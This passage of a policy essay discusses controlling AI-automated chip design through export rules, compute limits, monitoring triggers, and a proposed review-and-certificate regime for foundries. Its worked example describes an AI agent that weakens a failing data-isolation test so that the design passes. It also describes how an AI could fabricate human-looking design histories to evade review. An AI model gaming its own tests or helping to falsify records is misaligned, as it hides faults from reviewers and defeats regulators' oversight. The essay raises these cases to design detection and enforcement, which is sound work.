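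The foundry rule's legal status was uncertain for more than a year. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a separate set of worldwide limits on chip exports. Because the two rules were closely linked, some companies could argue that foundries no longer had to check designers outside China. In August 2026, the House Select Committee on China published a letter in which its chairman, John Moolenaar, asked BIS to confirm that the foundry rule still applied. He noted that many in the industry already seemed to be following it.

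*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule and tightened the foundry rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the changes took effect on 19 November and that BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027.

The main change affects designers based in, or owned from, China, Russia and other countries of concern, as well as Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. According to the South Korean newspaper Electronic Times (전자신문, 2026), these designers can no longer rely on a transistor count from the foundry or a packaging company. The foundry needs a licence unless BIS has accepted the designer itself.

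Foundries reacted at once. *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that TSMC stopped some orders at 16 nanometres and below until the customers obtained licences. This left Chinese designers mostly limited to much older 28- and 40-nanometre processes. Samsung also paused some deliveries. *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (박, 2026) names Baidu's chip business and ByteDance as affected customers, but notes that the size of the stoppage is unknown.

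The new version also affects chips for smartphones. An industry source quoted in the same article expects the United States to license most of these, but warns that waiting for a licence could seriously disrupt production. A foundry rule on AI-designed accelerators could similarly disrupt the production of harmless products if it were too broad.

A government could build on this system by adding questions about AI to the foundry's reports. But BIS chose the manufacturing process and transistor count because a foundry can verify the first immediately and the second with the packaging company. It also found that performance can be hard to judge from a design file, and that a foundry's contract may forbid it to analyse the file. A foundry would find it even harder to tell whether AI designed the chip.

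The legal basis would also be different, because the foundry rule rests on a law about exports that threaten national security or foreign policy. To limit how American companies design chips for their own data centres, the United States would probably need a new law. That law would have to define who counts as the designer when two companies share the work, as OpenAI and Broadcom did on Jalapeño, because otherwise each could leave the reporting to the other.

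### Limits on chips in use

A limit on deployed compute would avoid the question of who designed a chip. The November 2026 rule contains a possible model. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the exporter knows that the data centre will provide a large amount of computing to companies based in or owned from China, or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP:

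TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each operation

An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. About 760 H100s would reach the threshold, as would about 380 chips that were twice as fast. A limit on total TPP therefore cancels much of the advantage of a faster chip, whereas a limit on the number of chips would reward companies for using the fastest ones.

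The rule counts data centres together if they operate as one system, which makes it harder to stay below the threshold by spreading chips among several buildings. It also covers changes of use after the original sale. A company could still hide who the real customer is, as Huawei did at TSMC.

TPP does not measure everything that AI can improve. If an agent redesigned a chip to run at the same speed on half the electricity, the chip's TPP would not change. Faster memory would not change it either, though memory speed can matter more than arithmetic when a chip is running a finished model. A domestic limit on TPP would hold back the largest gains in speed but still let companies make chips cheaper to run, so it would slow the hardware loop without stopping it.

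The limit would also be poorly targeted, because it would apply equally to a hospital network and an AI company unless the rule made exceptions. Each exception would give companies a reason to describe their work differently. The export rule already exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that online shops use.

### Triggers and monitoring

Governments could pass a restriction that takes effect only when the hardware loop starts to speed up. For example, it could require human approval for new designs once the speed of AI chips had grown by more than 72% a year for two years. That growth rate is twice the recent one, and would double chip speed about every 15 months.

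If officials measured chips already in data centres, they would notice the change long after tape-out. Measuring designs at tape-out would warn them earlier, but they would have to rely on simulated performance.

A trigger based on design time would be easy to manipulate, as the nine-month and 16-month figures for Jalapeño suggest. If a rule covered chips designed in less than a year, a company could escape it by counting design time from its first meeting about the chip. Tape-out dates are more reliable because the foundry also records them. Officials could measure the time between a company's successive tape-outs, but they would have to allow for companies that work on several chips at once.

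Monitoring alone could provide the data for such a trigger. Foundries already collect much of the information a government would need when they prepare the quarterly reports on authorised designers. A public body could also test new AI models every few months on the same set of chip-design tasks, using realistic EDA tools and unpublished designs. The results would show how far automation had advanced, even if companies did not reveal how they worked.

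Monitoring is cheap and commits a government to little, but officials still have to respond to what they find. A law could specify in advance which findings would trigger restrictions, which would reduce the temptation to wait for more evidence. Something unrelated to AI, such as a breakthrough in materials, could also trigger them, so the law should give officials a short period to investigate before any restriction began.

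### China's tools and foundries

Chinese designers cannot yet do without American tools and the leading foreign foundries. If they could, an American rule would have little lasting effect on them. The three Western EDA companies have most of China's market, and Tom's Hardware describes their tools as far more versatile than Chinese ones.

Chinese companies have also depended on foreign manufacturers. Caixin's *美国新规收紧中国芯片企业海外代工渠道 影响何如？* (2026) reports that several Chinese AI chip companies were still using Samsung and TSMC when the November rule arrived. The article predicts that the rule will hurt Chinese companies that develop AI models but help Chinese foundries and makers of chip-manufacturing equipment.

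SMIC, China's largest foundry, is already growing. Counterpoint Research reports that it had record revenue in the third quarter of 2026, with strong demand from Chinese customers. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) found SMIC closing the gap with Samsung a quarter earlier. Revenue is a poor measure of SMIC's technology, though, because much of its business is in older chips. Without ASML's EUV machines, SMIC has to print fine features in several passes with older equipment, which costs more and tends to produce more faulty chips.

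Foreign foundries are a strong point of control today, but each use of that control gives China more reason to build alternatives. AI could speed this up by helping Chinese companies write better EDA tools. A restriction meant to last for decades would need China's agreement, and Chinese officials would want the same power to inspect American designers that American officials had to inspect Chinese ones.

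### What an inspector could see

A finished layout is a file of shapes for each layer of the chip. It may contain no sign of whether engineers or AI agents made it, because both use the same programs. Zang and colleagues point out that an agent's scripts still have to pass the ordinary compiler, timing and manufacturing checks. An unusual circuit might suggest that AI was involved, but people design unusual circuits too, and a company could ask an agent to imitate its engineers' style.

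An inspector at the designer's office could see much more:

| Evidence | What it could show | Who else has a copy |
|---|---|---|
| History of changes to the RTL | When each part changed, and under whose name | Often nobody |
| Records from EDA tools | How many times the tools ran, and when | Possibly the EDA company |
| Records of AI use | Which model worked on the chip, and for how long | The model's developer, if it is another company |
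| Interviews with engineers | Whether they understand the design | Nobody |
| Layout file | Size, process and number of transistors | The foundry |

A company could falsify its own design history, and an AI system could help by inventing a convincing series of small changes supposedly made by people. Records that another company also holds are harder to fake. A startup that rents its AI model and its EDA tools leaves records with both suppliers. Google designs its own chips with its own models in its own data centres, so an inspector would have fewer outside records to compare. The companies closest to a complete hardware loop could therefore be the hardest to inspect.

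One partial solution is to deter companies from editing their records later. Every week, a company could send the regulator a hash of its records. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The regulator would learn nothing about the design, but could later check that the company had not edited the records since. This would not help if the company had left something out from the beginning.

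A requirement is easier to enforce than a ban. If a rule requires a review, an inspector can ask to see the review, test its quality and punish the company if there isn't one. If a rule bans agents, the inspector has to show that a company used one in secret. The best evidence that a company broke a ban might come from its staff, so the rule would need to protect staff who report violations from dismissal.

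### One rule from specification to manufacture

Suppose a government adopted a rule for chips made at 16/14 nanometres or below, with at least 30 billion transistors in the finished package. It has four parts:

1. The designer registers the chip when it settles on the architecture.
2. It records every change that an AI agent makes to the design, and sends the regulator a weekly hash of the records.
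3. A qualified reviewer from outside the design team has up to 60 days to approve the design before tape-out.
4. The foundry may not make masks until it has a certificate containing the hash of the approved layout.

A startup with 40 engineers wants to build a 3-nanometre accelerator for running language models. It plans to put four dies of 150 square millimetres each in one package. If the process fits 150 million transistors into a square millimetre, each die has 22.5 billion, which is below the threshold. But the package has 90 billion in total, so the rule applies and the startup registers the project.

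The engineers write the specification, and an agent spends four weeks on the RTL, tests and layout, making 12,000 changes. A single reviewer would have to read nearly 300 changes every working day to finish in 60 days, so the reviewer concentrates on the riskiest ones, such as changes the agent made to a test after the design failed it.

One of these tests checked that the chip never sends one user's data to another. When the design failed, the agent changed the test to cover only the first thousand requests, and the design passed. The reviewer refuses to approve the design. The engineers restore the original test and find a fault in the memory controller, which the agent repairs. After a second check, the reviewer signs the certificate.

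At tape-out, the foundry calculates the hash of the layout and compares it with the one on the certificate. It doesn't have to read the design, so it breaks no contract. It also confirms the manufacturing process and the area of each die, and the packaging company later confirms that each package contains four dies. Engineers who make a late change to the layout need a new certificate, because the hashes no longer match. The regulator would have to offer a quick review for small corrections, or companies might put off fixing faults.

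Suppose the startup cheats by running the agent on its own servers and having engineers submit the agent's work under their own names. The reviewer sees what looks like a human design and might check the altered test less carefully. The certificate is genuine, and the foundry finds nothing wrong.

Other records could still raise suspicion. Suppose the EDA company logged 40,000 runs in a week, or 1,000 for each engineer. The startup could reply that ordinary scripts launched them. An inspector could then ask the engineers to explain parts of the circuit they claim to have designed. If they couldn't, the regulator would have good reason to investigate, though not proof.

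The rule would work much better against a startup that skipped the review, because the foundry would refuse to make the masks. The startup could look for a foundry in a country without the rule, but for a 3-nanometre chip its realistic choices today are TSMC, Samsung and Intel. It would find none if Taiwan, South Korea and the United States had all adopted the rule.
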